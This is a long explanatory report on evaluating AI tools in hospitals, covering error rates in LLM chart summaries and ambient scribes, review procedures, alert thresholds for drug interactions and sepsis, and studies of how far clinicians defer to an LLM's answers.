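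The San Diego tool ran on OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may fabricate less. In the more recent Stanford pilot, physicians who gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts reported fabrications in 2%, other inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, according to Stanford University. They judged 88 of the drafts to have no potential for harm. One physician considered a draft likely to cause moderate harm because it left out information about a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The two hospitals used their tools for different tasks, so comparing the results doesn't measure how much the models have improved, but physicians at both reported missing facts far more often than fabrications.

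Clinicians write faulty summaries too. The comparison that included the diabetes example used simulated primary care records. Its raters noted 11 wrong statements in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians', and they preferred the AI summary overall in 25 of 70 cases. In a Dutch hospital, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which ones an LLM wrote. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the LLM's versions were less complete, about equally correct and more concise. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the LLM's in 85.3%.

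NYU's evaluation had a different result for completeness. For each of 100 hospital stays from December 2023, Small and colleagues gave residents (doctors in specialist training) two draft summaries, one written by the LLM and one by the physicians who had treated the patient. The residents read the record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each draft. They changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the LLM's drafts were better to begin with.

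It could also mean that the residents overlooked errors in them. Senior physicians, who did not know which drafts came from the LLM, rated the edited LLM versions as more complete but slightly more prone to fabrication. In 200 ratings, they found the physicians' version freer of fabrications 52 times and the LLM's 19 times, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the three-minute limit may have let more errors through than normal practice would. Still, the result is a reason not to measure accuracy by the amount of editing.

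Few researchers have assessed how such errors could affect patients. Bednarczyk et al. (2026), in *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models*, reviewed 32 evaluations of clinical summaries. Sixteen analysed failures such as omissions and fabrications, eight examined usefulness, seven examined bias, and only one explicitly analysed risks to patient safety.

Definitions and methods also varied widely, so a clinic should check what each published error rate counts before comparing them. For example, if 1.5% of sentences are wrong and each summary has 20 sentences, about 26% of summaries will contain at least one wrong sentence, assuming errors are independent. A report could give either figure as "the error rate".

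### Errors that scribes add to the record

Writers sometimes cite figures for ambient scribes as evidence about chart summaries, although scribes work from a conversation and not from existing notes. Heymann (2026), in an article on OpenAI's new tool for querying Epic records, gives an error rate of about 26% for chart summaries and attributes it to a Mayo Clinic study of five platforms. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) is the source of that figure, and it tested five scribes. The researchers worked at Oregon Health & Science University and MedStar Health, and a Mayo Clinic journal published their results.

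Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated visits to each scribe and graded the notes against lists of key facts that two clinical experts had drawn up. On average, the notes omitted or misreported 26.3% of those facts, and omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors. The four commercial products had average error rates between 17% and 23%, while a free product reached 46%. The worst error concerned a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor in the recording called for immediate admission and antibiotics, but the free product's note said that the doctor would consider admission and give antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

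Clinicians who rated their own scribe's notes in ordinary practice reported fewer problems. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, they found omissions in 18% of 356 notes and an error with a risk of serious harm in 5.3%. These clinicians were volunteers who used a brief rating form and had no prepared list of facts to look for. Different products and patients may explain part of the gap between the studies, but a reviewer with a list will probably also find more omissions than one who only reads the note.

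Buyers may give accuracy little weight when they choose AI scribes, as happened in Ontario. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave two simulated recordings to companies that wanted to sell scribes to health care providers. All 20 products it approved had produced notes with inaccuracies, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Nine fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug than the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, and a product could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

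The auditor drew these counts from evaluators' comments on two recordings, so they can't establish how often the products make errors in practice. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, stressed that the errors occurred in testing, not in medical appointments. That is a fair point about harm, but the tests were meant to help choose a product. A more favourable study, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, rated the notes from six scribes used in Canadian primary care as good to excellent, but also found persistent omissions.

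The US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). The human notes scored higher in every case. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). The study probably overstates the difference in daily practice, because the clinicians were not writing between appointments and nobody corrected the AI drafts.

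Scribe errors matter to chart summaries because a signed note becomes part of the record. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, slides for a US National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee calls the result "laundered history". At the same workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a medicine that suppresses the immune system. She and the patient agreed to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

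Suppose a busy doctor signs a note like that. Months later, a chart summary lists tacrolimus among the patient's medicines and links to the signed note. A reviewer who follows the link will find that the record supports the statement. If another doctor has copied the medicine into a referral letter, the statement will seem to have two sources, although both come from the same mistake.

Errors in chart summaries can also spread into later notes. The UCLA trial's tool doesn't store its summaries in the chart, which prevents the most direct spread, but a clinician may still repeat a summary's mistake in a new note. Errors can spread more directly through discharge summaries. Stanford physicians used AI-generated text in 57% of their final notes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), and the San Diego tool takes discharge summaries as one of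 its main inputs. Nobody seems to have measured how often errors spread like this, and doctors were copying mistakes from note to note long before LLMs. A hospital can limit the problem by labelling AI-drafted text and correcting the original note whenever it finds an error. For medicines, it should also check the record against what the patient takes.

### A procedure for checking

A hospital should check a random sample of all the summaries its tool produces. User comments help find problems but can't replace that sample, because people may comment most when a summary is unusually good or bad. *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice* reports that in a Stanford pilot of inpatient chart summaries, 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries and commented on only 124.

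The sample should include extra patients with long records, many medicines or several recent transfers between wards, because evaluations can easily leave them out. NYU's evaluation included only stays of four to eight days, partly to stay within the model's input limit, so it gives little information about the longest stays. A hospital that includes extra complex patients should report their results separately, or weight each group by its actual share of patients before calculating an overall rate.

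For each patient, the reviewer should begin with the record and write down the facts that the next clinician will need. Only then should the reviewer open the summary, because reading it first may shape what the reviewer looks for. The search should cover scanned documents and notes that the tool does not read. Afterwards, the reviewer splits the summary into separate claims and looks for the source of each one, checking the date, the person it concerns and whether it is still true. For an imperfect summary of the 74-year-old patient, the results might look like this:

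| Record | Summary | Error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reaction to penicillin, in a scanned letter | No mention | Missing fact: the tool does not read scanned letters | Severe |
| Warfarin 3 mg a day since June | Warfarin 5 mg a day | Outdated dose, from a note in March | Severe |
| Her mother had a stroke | History of stroke | Wrong person | Moderate |
| Kidney function normal two years ago, not tested since | Kidney function recently normal | Wrong date | Moderate |
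| Admitted with heart failure in March | Admitted with heart failure in March | None | None |

Four of these five entries are wrong, but counting errors alone would give the stroke and the allergy equal weight. The reviewer can also grade each error by the harm it could cause if a clinician believed the summary and acted on it. In the test of five scribes, two clinicians graded each error on a scale from no harm to death and settled large disagreements by discussion. A hospital can also estimate how likely each kind of error is to reach a patient and deal first with errors that are both likely and severe.

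Recording where each error arose also helps in choosing a fix. A larger input limit will not stop the model from mixing up a patient and her mother, for example, and if the software never read a letter, a better prompt will not recover it.

The hospital should repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the rules for selecting notes. It can use the same set of records in every round to compare versions on the same patients, and add recent records to keep the test close to current work. It also helps to run the same records twice on the unchanged version, which shows how much summaries of the same patient vary without an update. A similar difference after an update may be only ordinary variation.

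### Human reviewers, LLM judges and word-overlap scores

Clinicians can recognise that a missing fact matters for a particular patient, but their reviews are slow and inconsistent. The senior physicians at NYU gave identical ratings in only 26% to 47% of comparisons, depending on which quality they were judging, though their ratings were usually within one step of each other. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (2024) identifies the resources required for expert review as a central obstacle to evaluation. At ten minutes per record, the time NYU allowed, one reviewer needs 25 hours to read 150 records, and long records will take longer.

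Word-overlap scores count how many words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. They are easy to compute but can be a poor guide to safety. Suppose the reference reads "Echocardiogram shows severe aortic stenosis". A summary that replaces "severe" with "moderate" shares four of the five words and scores 80%. "The aortic valve is dangerously narrowed" conveys the right meaning but shares only "aortic", so it scores 20%. A hospital might use such a score to notice that summaries have changed after an update, but not to decide whether they are safe.

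An LLM judge is a second model that compares the summary with the record and flags claims that seem unsupported. It can recognise different wordings of the same fact and check thousands of summaries. But it may miss what the first model missed, and if it receives only the notes the first model received, it can't find facts recorded elsewhere. It can also raise many false alarms. Duke found with Scout that most of the claims the judge flagged as errors had support in the chart.

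When errors are rare, many of the judge's flags will probably be false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and the judge catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the true ones, it will flag about 59 claims, of which about 50 are true. This can still save work, because a clinician has about 59 claims to check instead of 1,000. The clinician should also read some summaries that the judge passed, and the hospital can plant errors, including deleted facts, to see how many the judge misses.

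### What 150 clean summaries can establish

If a hospital checks 150 randomly chosen summaries and finds no serious errors, the true rate of summaries with serious errors could still be about 2%. At a rate of exactly 2%, each summary would have a 98% chance of being free of serious errors, so the chance that all 150 were free of them would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cutoff, so this sample rules out only rates above about 2%. When a sample contains no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of summaries checked gives a quick estimate of this limit, here 3 ÷ 150, or 2%.

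At 1,000 summaries a day, a 2% rate of serious errors would mean 20 a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the sample can't show that. At a 1% rate, or 10 serious errors a day, more than one in five such samples would still contain none.

The limit of 2% also assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit rises to about 4%, or 40 errors a day. Missing facts are especially easy for reviewers to overlook. If only 50 of the 150 summaries concerned patients with complex records, the limit for those patients is about 6%.

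To bring the limit down to one serious error a day, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no serious errors, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. The result would apply only to the version tested, and the supplier might well update the model before the reviewers finished.

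## Setting alerts for drug interactions and deterioration

Most prescriptions are safe and most patients on a ward don't have sepsis, so alerting software raises many false alarms even when it is usually right. A hospital setting up alerts has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real danger it catches, and how hard it should be for a clinician to dismiss an alert.

### How an interaction alert reaches the screen

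Interaction alerts come from a knowledge base, a database of medicines that can cause harm when taken together. An entry typically lists two medicines, the effect of taking both, its severity and a suggested response. When the clinician in the earlier example orders clarithromycin, the software searches for entries that pair it with any medicine on the patient's list and finds one for warfarin.

The severity grade describes how badly an interaction could harm patients in general. Scales often run from "minor" to "contraindicated", the grade for drug pairs that nobody should take together. The hospital chooses which grades produce an alert, and if it includes the lowest ones, clinicians will see many warnings about interactions that rarely hurt anyone.

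A patient-specific filter can remove warnings that don't apply. For example, spironolactone, a heart failure medicine, and potassium supplements both raise the level of potassium in the blood. Software without a filter warns every prescriber who orders both, while software with one can check the patient's latest blood test and interrupt only if potassium is high or hasn't been measured recently. But if the filter accepts a normal result from six months ago, it may suppress a warning that the patient needs.

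The last step is to decide when the alert appears and what it says. As Penda learned, it should appear before the clinician has explained the plan to the patient. It should also suggest what to do, such as "choose another antibiotic, or order an extra clotting test this week", because "Major interaction with warfarin" leaves the clinician to work that out.

Alerts generally improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review of dozens of studies, found a benefit in almost all of them. Most of the studies that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit.

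### Why most alerts can be false

An alert's sensitivity is the share of harmful orders that trigger it, and its specificity is the share of safe orders that don't. Its positive predictive value is the share of alerts that identify a real problem, which is how likely a given alert is to be right. Clinicians can't work this out from sensitivity and specificity alone, because it also depends on how common the problem is.

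Suppose clinicians enter 10,000 orders, 100 of them harmful, and the software has a sensitivity of 90%. The table shows the results at two levels of specificity.

| | 90% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Safe orders flagged | 990 of 9,900 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Total alerts | 1,080 | 189 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 48% |

At 90% specificity, 11 out of 12 alerts are false, because there are 99 safe orders for every harmful one. Increasing the sensitivity until the software caught every harmful order would raise the positive predictive value only from 8.3% to 9.2%. Raising the specificity to 99% removes nine out of ten false alarms without missing any more harmful orders.

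With real software, a stricter rule usually misses some true cases. But a hospital can also raise the predictive value by running an alert only where the danger is more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 orders were harmful, the less specific software would raise 900 true alerts and 900 false ones.

### What an override rate can reveal

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that physicians override up to 95% of safety alerts. Many of these overrides could reflect good judgement, although a rate this high looks like evidence of alert fatigue.

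Using the software with 90% specificity, a clinician with perfect judgement would override all 990 false alerts and none of the 90 true ones, an override rate of 92%. A tired clinician who dismissed 92% of the alerts at random would have the same rate, but would dismiss about 82 of the true alerts. Including the 10 that the software missed, about 92 of the 100 harmful orders would then go ahead, compared with 10 under perfect judgement.

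The override rate is more informative if the hospital also knows the alerts' positive predictive value. If clinicians overrode 95% of the 1,080 alerts, they would dismiss 1,026, of which at most 990 could be false. At least 36 overrides would therefore be mistakes, and possibly many more.

Override rates also change with the software's specificity. At 99% specificity, the clinician with perfect judgement would override 99 of 189 alerts, or 52%. If better alerts alone cut a hospital's override rate from 92% to 52% after a software upgrade, the hospital might wrongly conclude that its staff were paying more attention.

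Someone has to look at individual cases to tell whether prescribers override alerts out of judgement or fatigue. A pharmacist could review a random sample of followed and overridden alerts, without knowing what the prescriber did, and decide whether each alert was right for that patient. The hospital could then compare how often prescribers overrode the alerts that were right with how often they overrode the others. If the two rates are similar, prescribers aren't telling the alerts apart.

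The reasons prescribers enter for overriding an alert may help a little in identifying wrong overrides. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students who wrongly overrode a correct alert often gave the purpose of the medicine, such as "vomiting", or wrote that the patient usually took it, neither of which addresses the warning. Students who rightly overrode a false alert more often wrote that they had found no such interaction in the drug reference. But some of them also wrote about the patient's condition or usual medicines, so a poor reason doesn't prove that the override was wrong.

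### How forceful an alert should be

If clinicians dismiss too many true alerts, a hospital can make the alerts harder to dismiss. The strongest option is a hard stop, which blocks the order until the prescriber takes another step, usually calling the pharmacy.

| Display | What the prescriber must do | Main drawback | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | Easy to overlook | Common interactions that seldom cause serious harm |
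| Interrupting alert | Close it | Takes attention even when it is false | Serious dangers, if the alert is often right |
| Required reason | Type or select a reason | Invites stock answers | Serious dangers with known exceptions, if someone reads the reasons |
| Hard stop | Get the block lifted | Can delay treatment | Orders that are almost never right, if a delay is safe |

Penda's yellow and red alerts correspond roughly to the first two rows.

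*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial in Philadelphia of an alert close to a hard stop, which the two and their colleagues had published the year before. The alert was for prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. The trial included nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals. For half of them, the software blocked any order that would combine the two medicines. For the others, a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber to warn of the risk, as was already the policy.

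The blocking alert prohibited the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case the prescriber was supposed to call the pharmacy. Prescribers could also bypass the alert by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems, but they did so only seven times.

After 111 of 194 alerts (57%), the prescriber did not reorder the blocked medicine within ten minutes, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the group where the software only recorded when an alert would have appeared. At the second group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired result, so the block accounts for roughly 85 more. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

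But monthly safety checks also found that the alert had disrupted treatment for four of the 52 patients it concerned, or about one in 13. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The hospital's ethics board ended the trial early. Before the trial began, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

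It isn't clear whether the alert did more harm than good. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and as Strom and Schinnar note, nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both medicines to see how many had bled. The trial compared the block with a phone call. An ordinary interrupting alert that required clinicians to give a reason might have achieved much of the benefit with fewer delays, but the trial did not test one.

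The choice of medicines may have been part of the problem, because some patients urgently need both. An order for daily methotrexate to treat arthritis is a better candidate for a hard stop, because arthritis patients take the drug once a week, a daily dose can kill, and waiting an hour for a pharmacist to confirm the order does no harm. Any hospital that uses hard stops also needs someone who can lift a block at any hour, and it should check the next day that each patient whose order was blocked has received suitable treatment.

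Prescribers can also harm patients by following unsound alerts. The systematic review mentions an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. Surgical-site infections rose after a hospital introduced it, though other changes could have contributed.

### When silence looks like clearance

A clinician who trusts an alert system may also assume there is no problem when no alert appears, as in the amoxicillin example. But an allergy list may be empty because the patient has no allergies or because nobody asked about them.

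The prescribing experiment measured this effect. Each student worked through nine cases, three with accurate alerts, three with faulty alerts and three with no alerts. The faulty alerts missed the one dangerous medicine on the list to prescribe and warned against a safe one instead. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference.

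| | No alerts | Accurate alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students with no alerts missed the danger about half the time, and accurate alerts prevented most of those errors. With faulty alerts, students missed the danger 28.7 percentage points more often than with no alerts, a relative increase of 58%. Neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines made a clear difference. However, the longer lists may not have been much harder, since they hardly affected errors in the cases without alerts either.

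The missing alert may not explain the whole increase. In every faulty case, the students also saw a false alarm, and some may have removed the safe medicine it flagged, thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. A version of the study in which the software gave no alerts would separate the two effects. The students also had little prescribing experience, so the figures may not apply to experienced doctors.

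If clinicians in the earlier example performed like the students, they would catch about 51 of the 100 harmful orders without software. With software that flagged 90 of the orders, they would catch about 83 of those and 2 of the other 10, or 85 in total. They would catch 5 of the 10 unflagged orders if they stayed as vigilant as they were without software, so relying on the absence of an alert makes them miss about three more. The software is still well worth having on these figures, but the figures are probably too favourable. Students who had accurate alerts saw no false alarms, while clinicians in the example would see at least 99 and might pay less attention to the true ones.

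People are less likely to notice the mistakes of a reliable system, so a hospital that cuts false alarms to reduce alert fatigue may find that its staff check less when no alert appears. The hospital can still cut false alarms, but it should test the cases in which the software gives no alert as well as those in which it does. For example, it could enter dangerous orders for fictitious patients and count how many pass without a warning.

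The display could also show what the software has checked. "No allergies recorded, ask the patient" is more useful than a blank space. Lyell and colleagues report that prompts to verify have had little success so far, so it is uncertain whether such a message would change what busy clinicians do.

### From risk score to deterioration alert

A deterioration alert relies on a score that is updated as the patient's condition changes. Epic's sepsis model, for example, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but raises more false alarms.

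The first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2018, spread to hundreds of US hospitals before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of them but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). A patient it flagged had a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

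Researchers often summarise a model's accuracy as the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. The gap arose partly because Epic had treated sepsis as beginning when a clinician responded to it, while the Michigan team excluded scores from after that point.

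Of the 6,971 hospital stays the model flagged, only 183 involved patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of them. This figure may be more useful than the positive predictive value to a hospital deciding whether to adopt such a model, because an alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics adds little.

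Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and lets each hospital adjust it with its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on more than 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with an area under the curve of 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version on the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

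| Health system | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value, per patient | Alerts for each case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

A hospital can't copy another hospital's settings. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer, with Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

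The last two columns differ because the third counts each patient once, based on whether they developed sepsis at any time during the stay. The fourth counts every score above the threshold, based on whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. Patients in Michigan typically received 93 scores each, so one patient without sepsis could trigger many alerts. The third column is the relevant one for a hospital that adds patients to a watch list after their first alert. If the hospital sends a nurse to the bedside for every alert, the fourth is closer to the real workload.

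A hospital can reduce repeat alerts by silencing them for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts were still false. The risk is that a patient may get much worse during those eight hours. One safeguard would be to let a sharp rise in the score trigger a new alert during that time.

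The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model can't produce reliable scores that early without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 54% of cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Emergency department staff should not take the absence of an early alert as reassurance.

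According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis prediction model as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. A hospital with the first version has good reason to replace or retest it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that outside evaluations of that version found areas under the curve from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%.

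### Do sepsis alerts help patients?

A sepsis alert can help only if it leads to earlier treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality, so even an alert that is usually wrong may be worthwhile if staff can check it quickly. Among the cases it caught in the four-system study, the second Epic model typically flagged patients 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the study did not measure whether patients were treated sooner or more survived.

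The best-known evidence of benefit comes from studies published in 2022 of TREWS, a Johns Hopkins system tested at hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. After feedback from clinicians, its developers changed at least one hospital's version to raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. This makes false alarms less likely but gives clinicians less warning. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that across five hospitals TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, clinicians evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts, and 38% of the evaluated alerts proved to be sepsis. These figures look much better than Epic's, but the studies defined and counted cases differently, so they don't show how the two systems would compare in the same hospital.

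Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, credits TREWS with reducing deaths from sepsis and thinks its success owed much to the nurses and doctors who helped design it. He contrasts it with Epic's model, citing one health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. The contrast is suggestive, but he accepts the two systems differed in many other ways. He also calls the TREWS study a trial, but it was a cohort study that didn't randomly assign patients or hospitals to use the system, so hospitals or staff that responded promptly to alerts may also have given better care in other ways.

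Some randomised evidence suggests that alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of emergency care, describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. Only three of the 11 studies in the review looked beyond the accuracy of the predictions, and two of those reported better outcomes for patients.

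A hospital that buys a sepsis model should first run it without showing staff the alerts, set the alert threshold using its own patients' data, and work out how many alerts its nurses can assess in a shift. After turning the alerts on, it should measure the time to antibiotics and the number of patients who receive antibiotics they did not need. If it introduces the alerts ward by ward in random order, it can compare wards that have them with wards that do not have them yet.

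### Medication checks with LLMs

LLMs could reduce both false alarms and missed warnings, because they can process free text that fixed rules don't use. In the amoxicillin example, an LLM with access to the text of the scanned letter could have warned of the penicillin allergy despite the empty allergy list. It might also detect from the notes that a doctor had already considered an interaction and arranged extra blood tests, making another warning unnecessary.

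Ong and colleagues tested five LLMs on 40 fictional cases from 16 specialties. The cases contained 91 medication problems based on errors recorded at a Singapore hospital. Working alone, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified 51% of the problems, but only about 35% of the problems it reported were real. The worst model identified 16%. The cases averaged more than two problems each. Problems are rarer on ordinary charts, so an even larger share of Claude's warnings there would probably be false.

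The researchers also gave the models the hospital's own drug guidelines to consult. This helped the other four models but not the best one, which scored 49% with the guidelines. The researchers suggest this model may have given ambiguous advice when the guidelines conflicted with what it had learned in training.

Six pharmacists then reviewed some cases with the best model's output and some without it. They correctly identified 61% of the problems with the LLM and 46% without it. Among problems that could cause serious harm, they identified 66% with the LLM, about one and a half times the share they identified alone. But the overall differences between pharmacists with the LLM, pharmacists without it and the LLM alone were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). With so few pharmacists, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, or shown an apparent one by chance.

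The LLM seems to have made the pharmacists worse at one important task, identifying dosing problems. They identified 52% of them without it and 43% with it. The researchers think this may be because doses vary between countries and hospitals, while the model was trained on general text. If so, a hospital should test an LLM's dosing advice against its own guidelines before pharmacists see it, and might keep fixed rules for dose limits.

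*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) wrongly cites the Singapore experiment as showing that physicians detected significantly more errors with an LLM. The participants were pharmacists, and the difference was not significant. Anyone who sees the result in a sales presentation should check whether it repeats these mistakes.

The Penda studies offer prospective evidence from working clinics, but their LLM reviewed the whole visit, so they can't isolate the effect of its medication checks. The Singapore experiment did not include conventional interaction alerts, so it can't show whether an LLM should replace them. Its models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

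A hospital could make that comparison itself by running an LLM silently alongside its existing alerts for a few weeks. Pharmacists would review a sample of the orders that either system flagged, without knowing which had flagged them, and a sample that neither flagged. The first sample would give each system's positive predictive value, and the second would help the hospital estimate how many harmful orders both missed.

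## Measuring how far clinicians defer to the tool

A clinician who agrees with a tool may have reached the same conclusion alone, so agreement is weak evidence of deference. Researchers therefore need to know what the clinician would have decided without the tool. In the basic test, the clinician answers a question unaided, sees advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and then answers again. If the answer changes, the advice is the likely reason.

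### Two measures of reliance

The most informative cases are those in which either the clinician's first answer or the tool's answer is right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often clinicians adopt the tool's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the tool's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the tool's was wrong. A clinician who always followed the tool would score 100% for relative AI reliance and 0% for relative self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. Ideally, both scores would be 100%.

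In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used both measures in a study of 46 physicians who work in dermatology. They tested CORA, a tool that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then has an LLM answer from the passages it finds and cite them. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. After answering alone, the physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed the original choice. The researchers planted no errors and relied on CORA's own mistakes. Their invitations did not mention that some of its answers would be wrong.

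| Physician's unaided answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All decisions | | 736 | 608 |

The last two pairings follow by subtraction from the published totals. Relative AI reliance was 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3%, and relative self-reliance was 31 ÷ 48, or 64.6%. The physicians were far from deferring blindly, but they gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

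Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA had given a wrong answer in only 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, CORA had given the same right answer as the physician, who then changed it, perhaps by mistake or after reading something confusing in the passages.

Chanda and colleagues had no group that answered twice without seeing CORA, so they cannot rule out that some physicians improved just by thinking again. Judging from the table, this effect seems to have been small, since no physician found the right answer at the second attempt in the 44 decisions where physician and tool were both wrong. Those questions may have been unusually hard, though, and a wrong suggestion may have discouraged further thought.

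CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by copying its answers. On these questions, they lost more accuracy by failing to adopt CORA's right answers (61 times) than by abandoning their own right answers because of its wrong advice (17 times). But a multiple-choice question contains everything needed to answer it. In a clinic, a physician may have information that the tool lacks, and copying the tool's answer would mean ignoring it.

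### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Physicians relied on CORA much more when they thought its citations supported its answer. They adopted correct advice in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) when at least one passage seemed supportive, compared with 17 of 50 (34.0%) when none did.

The same habit made wrong advice harder to resist. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) when no passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in 8 of 23 (34.8%) when at least one did. These groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 17% to 53%. If physicians had kept their right answer in three more of those 23 cases, the figure would have been 48%.

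The researchers also did not assign the citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Physicians who were unsure about a question may also have been readier both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. The study therefore shows that perceived support and deference went together, but not how much one caused the other. To separate them, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

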